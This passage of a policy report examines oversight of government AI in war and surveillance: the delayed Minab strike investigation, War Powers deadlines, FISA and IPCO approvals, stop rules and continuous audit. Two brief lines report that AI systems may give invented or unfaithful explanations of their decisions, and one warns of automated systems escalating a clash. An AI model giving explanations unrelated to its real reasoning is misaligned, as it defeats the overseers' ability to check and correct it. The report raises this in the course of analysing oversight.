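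| 13 July | 135 | Senators' letter | 25 senators demand the findings by 20 July | 13,000 or more |
| September | 185–214 | UN fact-finding mission | Finds "reasonable grounds" to believe it was a war crime | 13,000 or more |
| 15 October | 229 | Military investigation | Press reports that the Pentagon is holding back the report | 13,000 or more |
| 5 December | 280 | Military investigation | Report still unpublished | 13,000 or more |

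The military did its own investigating, and fairly quickly. An official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that it had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. Michigan Public (2026) reported on 12 March that a formal investigation had begun after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, and that it would take months. According to a CNN story carried by KEYT, the Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside Centcom, who lawmakers say submitted a first version in April.

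If that is right, the investigator needed at most 50 days, and the report then sat for at least 219 days. Even the first version came too late to affect the main campaign. By then, American and Israeli forces had struck about 13,000 targets, and a ceasefire had begun or was about to begin.

Centcom, which carried out the strike, has held the report since April. The Pentagon has an argument for taking time. Cooper testified that the case was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Investigators had to interview everyone from the planners to the people who fired, and some of the evidence must be classified. In July, a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was ongoing.

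But the Pentagon has released findings faster before. It published its report on the 2015 hospital strike, which killed at least 42 people, after 209 days. It admitted that the 2021 strike, which killed ten civilians, was a mistake after 19 days, and the Air Force's inspector general presented his findings after 66. Crust News, again citing Bloomberg, says that Hegseth's advisers told staff not to release the Minab report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The complexity of the case doesn't explain why the release should depend on the date of an election. A month after the vote, the Pentagon had still not released the report.

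President Trump, meanwhile, first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. On 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us."

Members of Congress asked the right questions early, but their letters carried no penalty for failing to answer. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that by mid-March the military had confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war. This did not settle whether the tools played a part in Minab. In the July letter, members requested the full investigation, a public version and a plan to prevent a repeat. The letter's seven-day deadline passed without a published report.

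The Senate's draft defence bill would go further, withholding three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over the investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). The two chambers were still negotiating the bill in November, so the provision could take effect around ten months after the strike at the earliest. The penalty is mild, because a defence secretary can put up with fewer trips. Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January, day 309, and can then subpoena the report, though the administration can fight a subpoena for years.

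The inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) are reviewing the whole war, according to *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026). Federal law provides for such joint oversight when an overseas military operation lasts more than 60 days, so this review could not begin until after the heaviest bombing, which came in the first month. A review this broad may also include little about how one building stayed on a target list. If it takes a year, as the inspectors' faster surveillance reviews did, it will end in mid-2027.

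In September the UN mission concluded that the building was plainly recognisable as a school and that leaving the database out of date was worse than negligence, according to Crust News. The State Department dismissed the findings, and the UN cannot make the United States hand over its records.

The Minab strike drew attention because many children died and because reporters could match photographs, video and missile fragments. Most strikes leave less evidence. Cooper told the Senate committee in May that Centcom had one active civilian-casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions it had used. An official who spoke to The Intercept expected hundreds of cases from Iran and asked how Centcom's one remaining civilian-harm specialist, who had not yet finished the cases from Yemen, would get through them. For nearly all the other strikes, the military has not yet opened an investigation that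 lawmakers could demand to see.

### The War Powers clocks

Congress tried to limit how long a president can wage war without its approval when it passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973. A president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must end their involvement within 60 days of the report, or of the date it was due, unless Congress declares war, authorises the operation or extends the period. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the forces need the time to withdraw safely.

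Trump reported on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. Within a week of the first strikes, the Senate voted down a resolution to end the operation, and the House then narrowly voted down another. A ceasefire began in early April. Hegseth argued that it stopped the 60-day clock, and on 1 May Trump told Congress that the hostilities had terminated.

The resolution has no rule for pausing the clock. The administration can reasonably argue that forces are no longer in hostilities once they stop shooting, but the shooting did not stop for long. By early June, American forces had fired a missile into the engine room of an empty oil tanker, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio was saying that the war was over. In late November, O'Connor wrote, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. If every ceasefire ends one clock and new fighting starts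 another, a president can fight for far longer than 60 days without Congress voting for it.

Earlier presidents also found ways around the limit. President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, and his lawyers argued that Congress had authorised the campaign by paying for it. Members of Congress sued, but an appeals court ruled in 2000 that they had no standing. President Obama's administration said in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya were too limited to count as hostilities. The 1973 law also lets Congress order a withdrawal by a resolution that the president cannot veto, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes makes that power doubtful, so in practice opponents of a war need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

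A president who obeyed the 60-day limit could still do far more damage within it than before. At the average pace of the first month in Iran, the military could hit about 26,000 targets in 60 days. The limit was meant to give Congress time to decide whether to fight, and it does not regulate how the military picks targets in the meantime. Some lawmakers and researchers would instead tie limits to events, such as automatically stopping a targeting system after it contributes to civilian deaths.

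## Approval before use, notice deadlines and automatic stops

An automatic stop can take effect sooner than a lawsuit or an audit. Governments can also require an agency to get approval before it uses a system, or to notify an outside body within a set number of hours. These rules set the timing in advance, so the check doesn't have to wait for a leak or for someone who can prove harm.

| Rule | Clock | Track record | Weak point |
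|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court | Before use; draft due seven days ahead | Approved phone-record collection for 32 months on a false description | Relies on what the government tells it |
| UK double lock | Before use; within three working days if urgent | 13 refusals in 2024 | Covers getting the data more than analysing it |
| EU rule on live face recognition | Before use; request within 24 hours if urgent | In force since February 2025, with weak enforcement | Exempts armed forces and spy agencies |
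| Legal review of weapons | Before use, with no deadline | Few published reviews | The military reviews itself |
| Covert-action notice to Congress | Normally before the operation | President Reagan hid one operation for nearly ten months | Congress can't veto the operation |
| Notice of autonomous cyber weapons (proposed) | 72 hours after authorisation | Untested | Most oversight bodies can't lawfully receive it |
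| Stop after grave civilian harm (proposed) | On credible evidence | Untested in targeting | Somebody has to decide that the evidence is credible |

### What the surveillance court learned in 2009

For most intelligence surveillance inside the United States, the government must get a FISA court judge's approval before it starts. An ordinary application names a target, so the judge can weigh the evidence about that person or group. Judges couldn't do this for the NSA's phone records programme, because one order covered the records of millions of people's calls. They instead relied on the NSA to obey the rule that analysts could search the records only with numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism.

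On 15 January 2009 the government began to admit that the NSA had been breaking this rule since the first order in May 2006. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) described the violations in an order of 2 March. Every day, NSA software compared incoming records with an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested the agency's counterterrorism analysts. By January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, or 11 percent, had met the standard. Yet the agency had told the court in regular reports since August 2006 that it vetted numbers before adding them to the list.

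The NSA explained that some staff thought the rule applied only to records already in its archive, not to those still arriving. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". Still, much of what his order describes looks like confusion. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, and none of them corrected it. The agency conceded that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records with 2,373 unapproved numbers without realising which database they were using. The NSA retrained them and changed the software, but the following winter two analysts ran another 280 unapproved numbers.

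In February 2009 the U.S. government (2009) asked the court to leave its order unchanged because it was already fixing the problem. Days before Walton ruled, the government reported more violations and said it had dealt with those too, according to Lawfare's *Latest NSA Documents IV*. Walton concluded that the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". He let the NSA keep collecting records but barred analysts from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved each request. If someone's life was in immediate danger, the NSA could search first but had to tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. After reviewing the whole system, the NSA reported further mishandling that September, according to Homan and Kincaid (2014).

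The court restricted the programme 46 days after the first admission, while the public courts took 23 months after Snowden's leak to rule on it. But the court had taken almost 32 months to learn that anything was wrong. Its judges had known about the programme from the first day, but not what the software did. The alert list was simple software that only checked whether two phone numbers matched. An agency would find it much harder to describe a model that ranks callers by how suspicious they seem, and each new version could make the description wrong.

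### The British double lock

In the United Kingdom, a minister usually decides whether to issue a warrant to intercept communications, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve it. The commissioners work with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects the agencies and police forces that use these powers.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an urgent warrant can take effect before a judicial commissioner approves it. The commissioner must then decide by the end of the third working day, and a refusal ends the warrant and bars its renewal (*Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases*). In 2020, the limit was temporarily extended to nine working days because of the pandemic. An agency can learn a lot from someone's messages in three days, so the urgent procedure limits the intrusion but doesn't prevent it.

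Because IPCO inspects as well as approves, it can compare what an agency told the judge with what the agency later did. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 393 IPCO inspections that year. The FISA court had no inspectors to send to the NSA. A routine visit might not have uncovered the alert list, since the NSA's own lawyers had misunderstood it, but an inspector could have asked for the list and checked a sample of the numbers.

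A warrant mostly covers how an agency gets data. If the agency later runs a new AI tool on that data, IPCO is more likely to examine the tool in an inspection after use has begun than to review it beforehand. In 2024 IPCO adopted a framework for identifying such tools, including AI features in ordinary office software.

The commissioners also have some influence over the data agencies use to train models. A 2024 law created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Draft government guidance suggested that using a dataset to build machine-learning models could affect whether it qualifies. IPCO agreed, but warned that this use might be a reason to treat the data as more private.

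### Live face recognition in the European Union

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except to look for certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes. For these exceptions, a judge or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case, police can start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours, according to *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission's *Recital 35* describes urgent cases as those where asking first was effectively impossible. If the authority refuses authorisation, police must stop at once and delete the data.

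The 24-hour deadline applies to the request, and the article sets no equally firm deadline for the answer. One authorisation can also cover many people. If South Wales Police had needed approval for each of its early deployments, each approval would have covered about 10,000 faces.

Countries must pass their own law before their police can use the exceptions. Sweden's parliament passed one in May 2026, allowing live facial recognition when it is "absolutely necessary" to find particular people, such as kidnapping victims (the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition* lists the cases). The law was due to take effect on 1 July, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*.

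A rule that requires permission in advance still needs somebody to act when police don't ask for it, and Hungary's government may not want to comply. In March 2025 it changed its laws to let police use face recognition to identify people at banned events such as Pride marches. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* argues that this breaks the EU ban. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that 31 organisations later complained that many member states had missed the deadline to name a regulator and that the Commission had been slow to respond. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries press for law enforcement considerations in AI law guidelines*, 23 governments backed a letter asking that the EU's guidelines not weaken law enforcement.

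Because the act exempts national security, an intelligence service could run the same cameras without asking anyone under this rule.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions creates a form of advance approval for weapons. It requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

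The military's own lawyers usually do these reviews, and the treaty doesn't require the state to publish the results. Malik and colleagues note that no state has publicly disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews stop anything.

Targeting software such as Maven may also fall outside a review designed for weapons, because it suggests targets but doesn't strike them. The House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend its AI policy to software that influences targeting and planning, according to Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. Even then, reviewers would have to keep up with Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of release. A missile behaves much the same for years, so a lawyer can approve it once, but a new model may treat an old satellite image differently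 than the previous model did.

### Telling Congress

American law already has several deadlines for telling Congress about secret operations. The best known applies to covert action, in which the United States tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. The president must sign a written "finding" that the operation is necessary, and must normally notify the intelligence committees before it begins. If he has to act before there is time to write the finding, he has 48 hours to write it. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the most senior members of the two committees.

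Congress tightened these rules after a president ignored them. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan signed a finding for secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Members learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them. A 1991 law required findings to be in writing and barred presidents from approving an operation retroactively. Presidents can still give notice late if they do so "in a timely fashion" and explain why.

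Different rules apply to military operations. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of certain operations to kill or capture a particular person, and of any cyber operation that the law counts as "sensitive". It has to report its other offensive cyber operations only in a quarterly briefing, so members may not hear of one for three months or more. The briefing summarises these operations, so members may never learn who authorised them.

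In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast about her book of the same name, Ashley Deeks suggests overseeing the most dangerous uses of AI, such as systems that can kill people or lead to their detention, in much the same way as covert action. The president would have to approve these uses personally, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. If a system made serious mistakes, Congress could cut off its funding until it reached a set level of accuracy.

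Deeks thinks notice could also influence what agencies buy. If officials expect members of Congress to ask why a system picked one target over another, they have a reason to choose a system that produces explanations. She concedes that those explanations may be invented. Notice by itself also doesn't give members a way to object. Selected members knew about Stellar Wind almost from the start, and it still ran for more than five years.

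### The 72-hour proposal

Malik and colleagues have proposed a new deadline for one kind of AI. Their rule would apply to an offensive cyber weapon that can act without a person approving each attack and that could damage civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising it, the government would have to tell a legislative committee cleared to see secrets. The notice would cover:

- confirmation that an internal record shows who deployed the weapon and who commanded the deployment;
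- confirmation that someone had weighed the likely harm against the military purpose;
- the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects.

The committee would not receive the underlying evidence, but it could question in closed session the technical staff who did the review. Malik and colleagues reason that a false statement is easy to write, but that several people would find it hard to keep up the same false story under repeated questioning. A member could ask a named reviewer whether he had read the authorisation record and who had signed it. The committee would then publish a summary with secrets removed.

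To see whether existing committees could do this, they scored six on access to classified material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings and authority over AI or cyber operations.

| Committee | Legal right to classified material? | Could it receive the notice today? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | No | The prime minister must agree that the operation isn't ongoing |
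| US intelligence committees | Yes | Only for covert action | Military cyber operations go to the defence committees |
| Australian joint intelligence committee | Yes | No | The law excludes particular operations, even finished ones |
| French intelligence delegation | Yes | No | The law withholds ongoing operations and the orders behind them |
| German oversight panel | Partly; the government can refuse | No, for military operations | It doesn't oversee the armed forces' cyber units |
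| Indian defence committee | No | No | It has no right to secret briefings |

Of the six committees, only the American pair might be legally able to receive such a notice today. Five of the six can see at least some secret material and meet in private, but Malik and colleagues note that the laws granting this access often exclude current operations. They suggest that governments granted it on the understanding that legislators would not interfere with operations under way.

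They tested the scoring by having a language model repeat it three times from the same laws. The model matched only 53 percent of their individual scores exactly, mostly because it gave the committees lower scores. All three runs still found that only the American committees could receive the notice. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't replace a second team of human lawyers, but the main finding depends on the wording of a few statutes that anyone can read.

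Malik and colleagues would borrow Canada's rule, under which a minister can block a review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. They would also require the government to hand over the authorisation record within 72 hours. The committee might then have to wait to investigate, but the government couldn't claim years later that no record existed.

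The proposal's main weakness is that the government would control when the deadline starts. In its first version, the duty begins only after an internal finding about who commanded the deployment, so officials could avoid it by never making the finding. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend tying the duty to the authorisation. They know of no direct evidence that the threat of questioning in secret would keep officials honest, and nobody has tested the scheme.

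The notice period does have the advantage of starting at authorisation instead of first use. If the military approves a weapon weeks before it needs it, the committee could have the notice before the first attack. If the military approves and launches the weapon on the same day, the attack might be over before the notice arrives. In either case, the committee could not order a stop.

### Stopping after a disaster

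After the strike on the school in Minab, nothing in American law required the military to pause the systems behind it. Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", under which the Pentagon would have to suspend the relevant AI system in comparable missions when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. An independent body would then review the data and the approvals, and the Pentagon would have to explain the system's role publicly.

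Hudson compares this to the "error budget" in software engineering. If a service fails more often than its engineers agreed to allow, they stop releasing new versions until they fix it. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also recommended that armed forces retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality.

Aviation has the best-known version of such a stop. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and the US regulator let the plane keep flying. A second one crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. China grounded the plane the next day. The United States followed two days later, 135 days after the first crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died, but the regulator grounded 171 aircraft the next day.

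Grounding an aircraft isn't fully automatic, because a regulator has to decide to do it. It works fairly well because the regulator doesn't fly the planes, investigators can recover flight recorders, and everybody knows which aircraft are the same type. In a war, the military would be both operator and regulator, the wreckage would usually be in enemy territory, and people might disagree about which system was to blame. Nobody outside the government knows whether AI picked the school in Minab, so a rule that suspended Maven might have suspended a system that wasn't at fault. Suspending strikes on buildings from old target lists would have addressed the reported fault more directly.

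The US military already accepts this kind of pause when its own people die. A V-22 Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight airmen. A week later the military grounded its whole Osprey fleet for about three months.

A stop rule would also weaken the incentive to strike faster than the target list can be checked. Suppose that a force makes one grave mistake every N strikes on average, hits r targets a day, and must pause for P days after each mistake. Its average pace over a long campaign is

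average pace = N / (N/r + P)

Suppose a force makes one mistake every 500 strikes and must pause for seven days to investigate each one. If it carries out 20 strikes a day between pauses, it averages about 16 a day overall. If it carries out 1,000 a day, it averages about 67, so it is 50 times faster between pauses but only about four times faster overall. Even with faster software, the average can't exceed the number of strikes per mistake divided by the length of the pause, which here is about 71 a day. The force can raise that limit only by making fewer mistakes per strike or investigating them more quickly.

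An automatic stop would give commanders a reason not to find mistakes. Centcom's civilian-harm team had already shrunk to one person, and a force that doesn't investigate a strike would never trigger a stop. Some of the evidence would therefore have to come from outside the military, but an enemy could then exaggerate or stage an incident to halt the attacks. As a compromise, outside evidence could start a short pause, which an independent reviewer could end within days if the evidence proved weak. In Minab, the military's initial review pointed to American responsibility within five days, when most of the campaign's strikes were still to come.

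### Rubber stamps, one-sided evidence and haste

Critics say that people who approve applications every day stop refusing them, and the British figures seem to support this claim. In 2024 the commissioners refused one of 3,059 applications to intercept communications and eight of 3,036 to hack into devices. Counting applications to use other powers, they refused 13 of about 7,200.

Refusals are a poor measure of oversight, because agencies can fix or drop a weak application before anyone formally refuses it. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the FISA court considered 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, changed eight and denied none. But the government has to submit a draft a week ahead, and the court's staff and judges can object to it. With drafts and applications for physical searches included, the court received 257 applications. It granted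 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely, so it changed or rejected 39 percent.

IPCO's staff handle requests for phone and internet records, such as who called whom, in much the same way. In 2024 they rejected only 65 applications but sent back 29,129, about 9 percent of their decisions, for more work. The most common fault was that applications didn't show the data was necessary. Sending applications back does some good, but neither figure measures how many bad applications the staff approved.

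Workload is a more serious worry. The UK's 13 commissioners each work 80 days a year. At 2024 volumes, each makes about seven decisions per working day and also helps with inspections. IPCO's budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4 percent, although demand is rising. An approver short of time will probably rely more on the agency's summary.

The agency also writes the summary, and usually nobody argues against it. The NSA made false reports on the alert list, and MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave false evidence to two courts about an informant known as Agent X. *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2026), which IPCO published in July, examines how MI5 came to do so. Overseers don't always see the documents they ask for. In 2023 the British Foreign Secretary withheld some assessments from the commissioner, the first such refusal by any public authority,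 and the commissioner did not get them until September 2024.

Since 2015 the FISA court has been able to hear from outside lawyers, and it generally has to consider appointing one in cases that raise new legal questions. It must report how often it appoints one and how often it decides not to, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* publishes the figures every year. An outside lawyer could have challenged the legal theory behind the phone programme in 2006, but probably wouldn't have found the alert list. That would have taken an engineer with access to the system, because the lawyer would have read the same inaccurate reports as the judges.

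Agencies may use urgent procedures when they don't need to. In 2024, 9 percent of British interception warrants and 19 percent of warrants to hack devices were urgent. Some emergencies, such as kidnappings, can't wait for a judge. But the FBI's "exigent letters" often cited emergencies that didn't exist, and IPCO has complained that police mark too many requests for phone records as urgent. A deadline after the fact helps only if somebody checks whether the emergency was real.

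### The value of friction

Kristen Eichensehr and Deeks argue in their article *Frictionless Government* that disagreement inside a government can protect it from bad decisions. Normally, the two parties, the branches of government and rival agencies test one another's plans. When nearly everyone agrees, as Washington largely does about competing with China, nobody has much reason to ask hard questions. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in 45 days, when the country was similarly united. Deeks looks for checks from groups that may not be part of such a consensus, such as foreign allies. They share secrets with the United States and can refuse to cooperate if their own lawyers object to how it uses AI.

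The case against such checks goes back at least to Alexander Hamilton, who argued in 1788 that one president could act with more decision, secrecy and speed than a group. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule apply this view to modern emergencies. They argue that legislators and judges know too little and move too slowly to manage a crisis, so they should mostly defer to the executive, which still has to worry about elections and public opinion. On this view, slow checks lead to deaths without making the government much more careful. The argument is weaker when the public can't see what the executive is doing.

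Alan Rozenshtein raises a related objection in the podcast with Deeks. Self-driving cars already crash less often than human drivers, he argues, so delaying them after one bad accident could kill more people than it saves. AI might likewise come to follow the laws of war better than a tired soldier. Deeks thinks the argument is reasonable but doubts that programmers can easily write the law into software. She cites an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked 52 programmers in three groups to automate the enforcement of a speed limit. Given the same driving data, the groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets, because each group had to decide questions such as whether three seconds of speeding counted. The rule against attacks whose expected civilian deaths are excessive compared with the military advantage is far vaguer than a speed limit.

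In a talk that Handrinos (2026) describes in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, Deeks accepted that the United States and its allies will have to answer cyberattacks faster than people can. She also warned that two automated systems could escalate a clash into a war almost by accident.

The harm from delay depends on what needs approval. If independent judges had to approve each strike at the pace of the British commissioners, 1,000 targets a day would keep more than 140 of them busy, and a missile launcher would often move before they decided. Approving a whole system once takes much less work, and the military can do it in peacetime. But like the FISA court in 2006, the approvers would then rely on a description of software that will run for years without their further review.

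Buildings don't move, so there is usually time to check each one. The school in Minab had been separate from the naval compound for about ten years, and reviewing its address at any time before the war would not have delayed any attack.

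## Continuous audit, limits built into models and refusals by suppliers

Approval in advance depends on the agency's description of a system, and an audit usually comes long after the agency starts using it. Some checks work while the system is running. An inspector can examine each search soon after it happens, engineers can build a legal limit into the software, and the company that supplies a model can refuse to let the government use it for certain purposes.

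### Checking every search

An ordinary audit samples old records. A continuous audit would check every search, or every target that software recommends, in roughly these steps:

1. The agency's system records each use: who searched, for what, when, under what legal authority and with which version of the model.
2. It sends the record straight to a log that the agency doesn't control. Each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so anyone who altered an old entry would break all the later codes.
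3. Software checks each entry against fixed rules, such as whether someone approved the search and whether the approval has expired. A language model can also read the written reason and judge whether it justifies the search.
4. An outside inspector sees the suspicious entries at once, along with a random sample of the rest.
5. The inspector asks the employee to explain and decides whether the search broke a rule.
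6. Someone with the power to do so withdraws the employee's access, switches off the function or reports the breach to a court.

The Justice Department already does part of what a continuous audit would do for the FBI's searches of Section 702 data. Every week its National Security Division receives a log of the searches that FBI staff labelled as being about Americans, and its lawyers review all of them. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that the lawyers checked 9,089 searches from the year after April 2024 and found that 127, or 1.4 percent, broke the rules. In 37 of those someone had mistyped the search term, and in 18 the employee didn't have enough facts to justify the search.

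This review is much faster than an audit, but it isn't independent. The FBI supplies the log, the lawyers can't access its search system themselves, and both the FBI and the lawyers answer to the attorney general.

Auditors elsewhere use software to check whole sets of records. Brazil's federal auditors have a program called Alice that reads new government tenders every day and emails them about suspicious ones, sometimes before bidding closes. Their audit court can then suspend the tender. In January 2023 a joint office of American inspectors general reported that it had screened more than 33 million applications for pandemic loans and found over 69,000 questionable Social Security numbers behind $5.4 billion in loans, which the government had already paid out. Both checks are easier than auditing surveillance, because the records aren't classified and many of the tests are simple.

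### The FBI changes a default

A change to a default setting did more to reduce the FBI's searches for Americans than years of review had. Until 2021 the FBI's main search tool included Section 702 data automatically, so staff often searched Americans' messages without meaning to. That year the FBI reversed the default on orders from Justice Department leaders, so users had to choose to include the data. The FBI made 2,964,643 searches for Americans in the year to November 2021 and 119,383 in the year after, a fall of 96 percent.

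That comparison somewhat overstates the change, because most of the jump in 2021 came from one investigation of foreign hackers, in which staff ran search terms in large batches. Compared with the 852,894 searches of the year before, the fall is 86 percent. The FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches in June 2021, but when the FISA court reviewed the first three months of figures, it called the software changes the "only apparent explanation" for the drop.

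The FBI also later changed its counting method so that repeated searches for the same term count once, but this doesn't explain the fall. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* gives counts under the older method, which fell 94 percent, from as many as 3.4 million to around 200,000.

The remaining searches also met the legal standard more often. Of those the Justice Department reviewed, 9.4 percent fell short in 2021, 3.1 percent in 2022 and under 1 percent in the year after April 2024. Staff now had to give a reason for each search, at first by picking one from a list and later by writing their own. From September 2023 they had to write it before the search ran, because some staff had found ways to read the results without giving a reason.

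Once in place, a default applies to every search without anyone having to discover a breach first. But the FBI took about five years to adopt one. Justice Department lawyers began to see a sharp rise in improper searches around 2016. The FISA court ruled in 2018 that the FBI's procedures, as staff carried them out, violated the statute and the Constitution. A senior Justice Department official, quoted in Techdirt's *DOJ Inspector General Finds FBI Is Playing By Its Own FISA Rules*, said the lawyers hadn't caught the problem sooner because they could review only a limited sample of searches.

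### Ten thousand searches a day

The lawyers can now read every search labelled as being about an American because there are only about 25 a day, down from about 8,100 in 2021. If an agency made 10,000 searches a day and 1.4 percent of them broke the rules, the rate in the FBI's recent log, there would be 140 breaches a day.

The other numbers here are assumptions. A reviewer needs ten minutes per search and so can check 48 in an eight-hour day. Sorting software flags 90 percent of the breaches but wrongly flags 5 percent of the lawful searches. Reviewers read everything it flags, plus 100 of the remaining searches chosen at random.

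| Each day | People read everything | Software sorts first |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that people read | 10,000 | 719 |
| Reviewers needed | 209 | 15 |
| Breaches the software flags | – | 126 |
| Breaches it misses | – | 14 |

The random sample measures what the software misses. It would turn up about one missed breach a week, so the inspector would notice within a few months if the software started missing many more.

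Speed matters as much as staffing. If all 140 daily breaches come from one cause, such as an out-of-date instruction, a year-long audit will report it after about 51,000 breaches. A weekly review would catch it after at most 980, and a daily one after at most 140.

But even with sorting, flagged searches increase in proportion to total searches, so if use doubled every quarter, the inspector would need 209 reviewers again after a year. The inspector could keep up only if the software also improved. Reducing false alarms would help most, because four in five flagged searches are lawful. If the software flagged 0.5 percent of lawful searches instead of 5 percent, six reviewers would be enough.

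False alarms also make reviewers less attentive. If four alerts out of five are false, people will start to dismiss the fifth without reading it. Staff reportedly ignored on-screen warnings before the Minab strike.

### Who controls the log

The strongest objection to continuous audit is that an inspector can see only what the agency's software records. In August 2024, four months after Congress ordered a review of every FBI search for an American, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main search tool. An employee looking at a foreign target's messages could pick a name from a list of people the target had talked to and read that person's messages. The FBI had never treated this as a search, so the system kept no record of it, and staff didn't need a lawyer's approval or a written reason.

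Nobody can say how often staff used the filter on Americans. Just Security argues that the official totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore incomplete and that other tools may have the same flaw. The lawyers judged that most of the filtered searches would probably have been lawful, because each one only narrowed a search that staff had already made. That seems likely, but nobody can check it without records. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, several months after the lawyers learned of it, and later turned it back on with proper logging.

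The lawyers can't log in to the tool, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it and have found faults that way. So even if the log is perfect, somebody still needs to inspect the system itself.

Mislabeled searches cause a similar problem, because the weekly review covers only searches that FBI staff mark as being about Americans. When the lawyers sampled searches that staff had marked as being about foreigners, 0.6 percent were about Americans. One employee who was following outdated guidance made more than half of those mistakes. In an earlier case, another employee deliberately used the wrong label to avoid having to write a reason. The FBI can also overcount. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, it counts all 50 as searches for Americans, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security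 Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

Web browsers face a similar problem with the certificates that prove a website is genuine. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued them, and somebody used fake certificates to spy on Iranians' email. Google's Chrome now rejects a new certificate unless it comes with a receipt from a public log. A government database could work the same way and release a record only after an outside log had confirmed the request. If the log covered every record that staff opened, it would have revealed the FBI's use of its filter, however the FBI defined a search.

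Such a log would itself be dangerous, because it would list everyone the government was interested in, and foreign spies would want it badly. The inspector would need security as good as the agency's. An agency could also copy its data into a second system without a log, though that would be deliberate and much harder to explain as a mistake.

### Reviewing whether the agency was right

Continuous audit can find a missing approval, but not necessarily a bad decision. American courts have mostly given up on judging the substance of technical decisions, because generalist judges can't redo the experts' work. While the Supreme Court was considering a case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts instead ask whether the agency gave reasons and followed the right steps.

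Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could let overseers review the substance of decisions again because it reduces the work of review. A court or committee could have a model read the whole record, find the assumptions the decision depends on and test them. Checking a decision usually takes less work than making it, and an overseer can run as many copies of a reviewing model as it can pay for. Overseers could then review every case and save human attention for the hard ones.

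Three of Caputo's proposals could work with present technology. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system that recorded its purpose, test results and versions. A significant update to a system would count as a change to the rule it applies, so the agency would have to follow the legal process for changing rules. And courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited its AI to a set standard. The proposal on updates would conflict with Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days, because someone would first have to decide whether each new model changed how the department applied its rules.

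More ambitiously, Caputo hopes to examine a model's reasoning directly. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. If their methods become reliable, an inspector could check whether a system had relied on something the law forbids, which nobody can do with a human official's brain. Caputo admits that the methods are immature and that a model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. For now, a simpler test is to change one fact in a file and run it again. If a traveller's risk score falls when the inspector deletes a political meeting from her record, the score depended on the meeting, whatever explanation the model gives.

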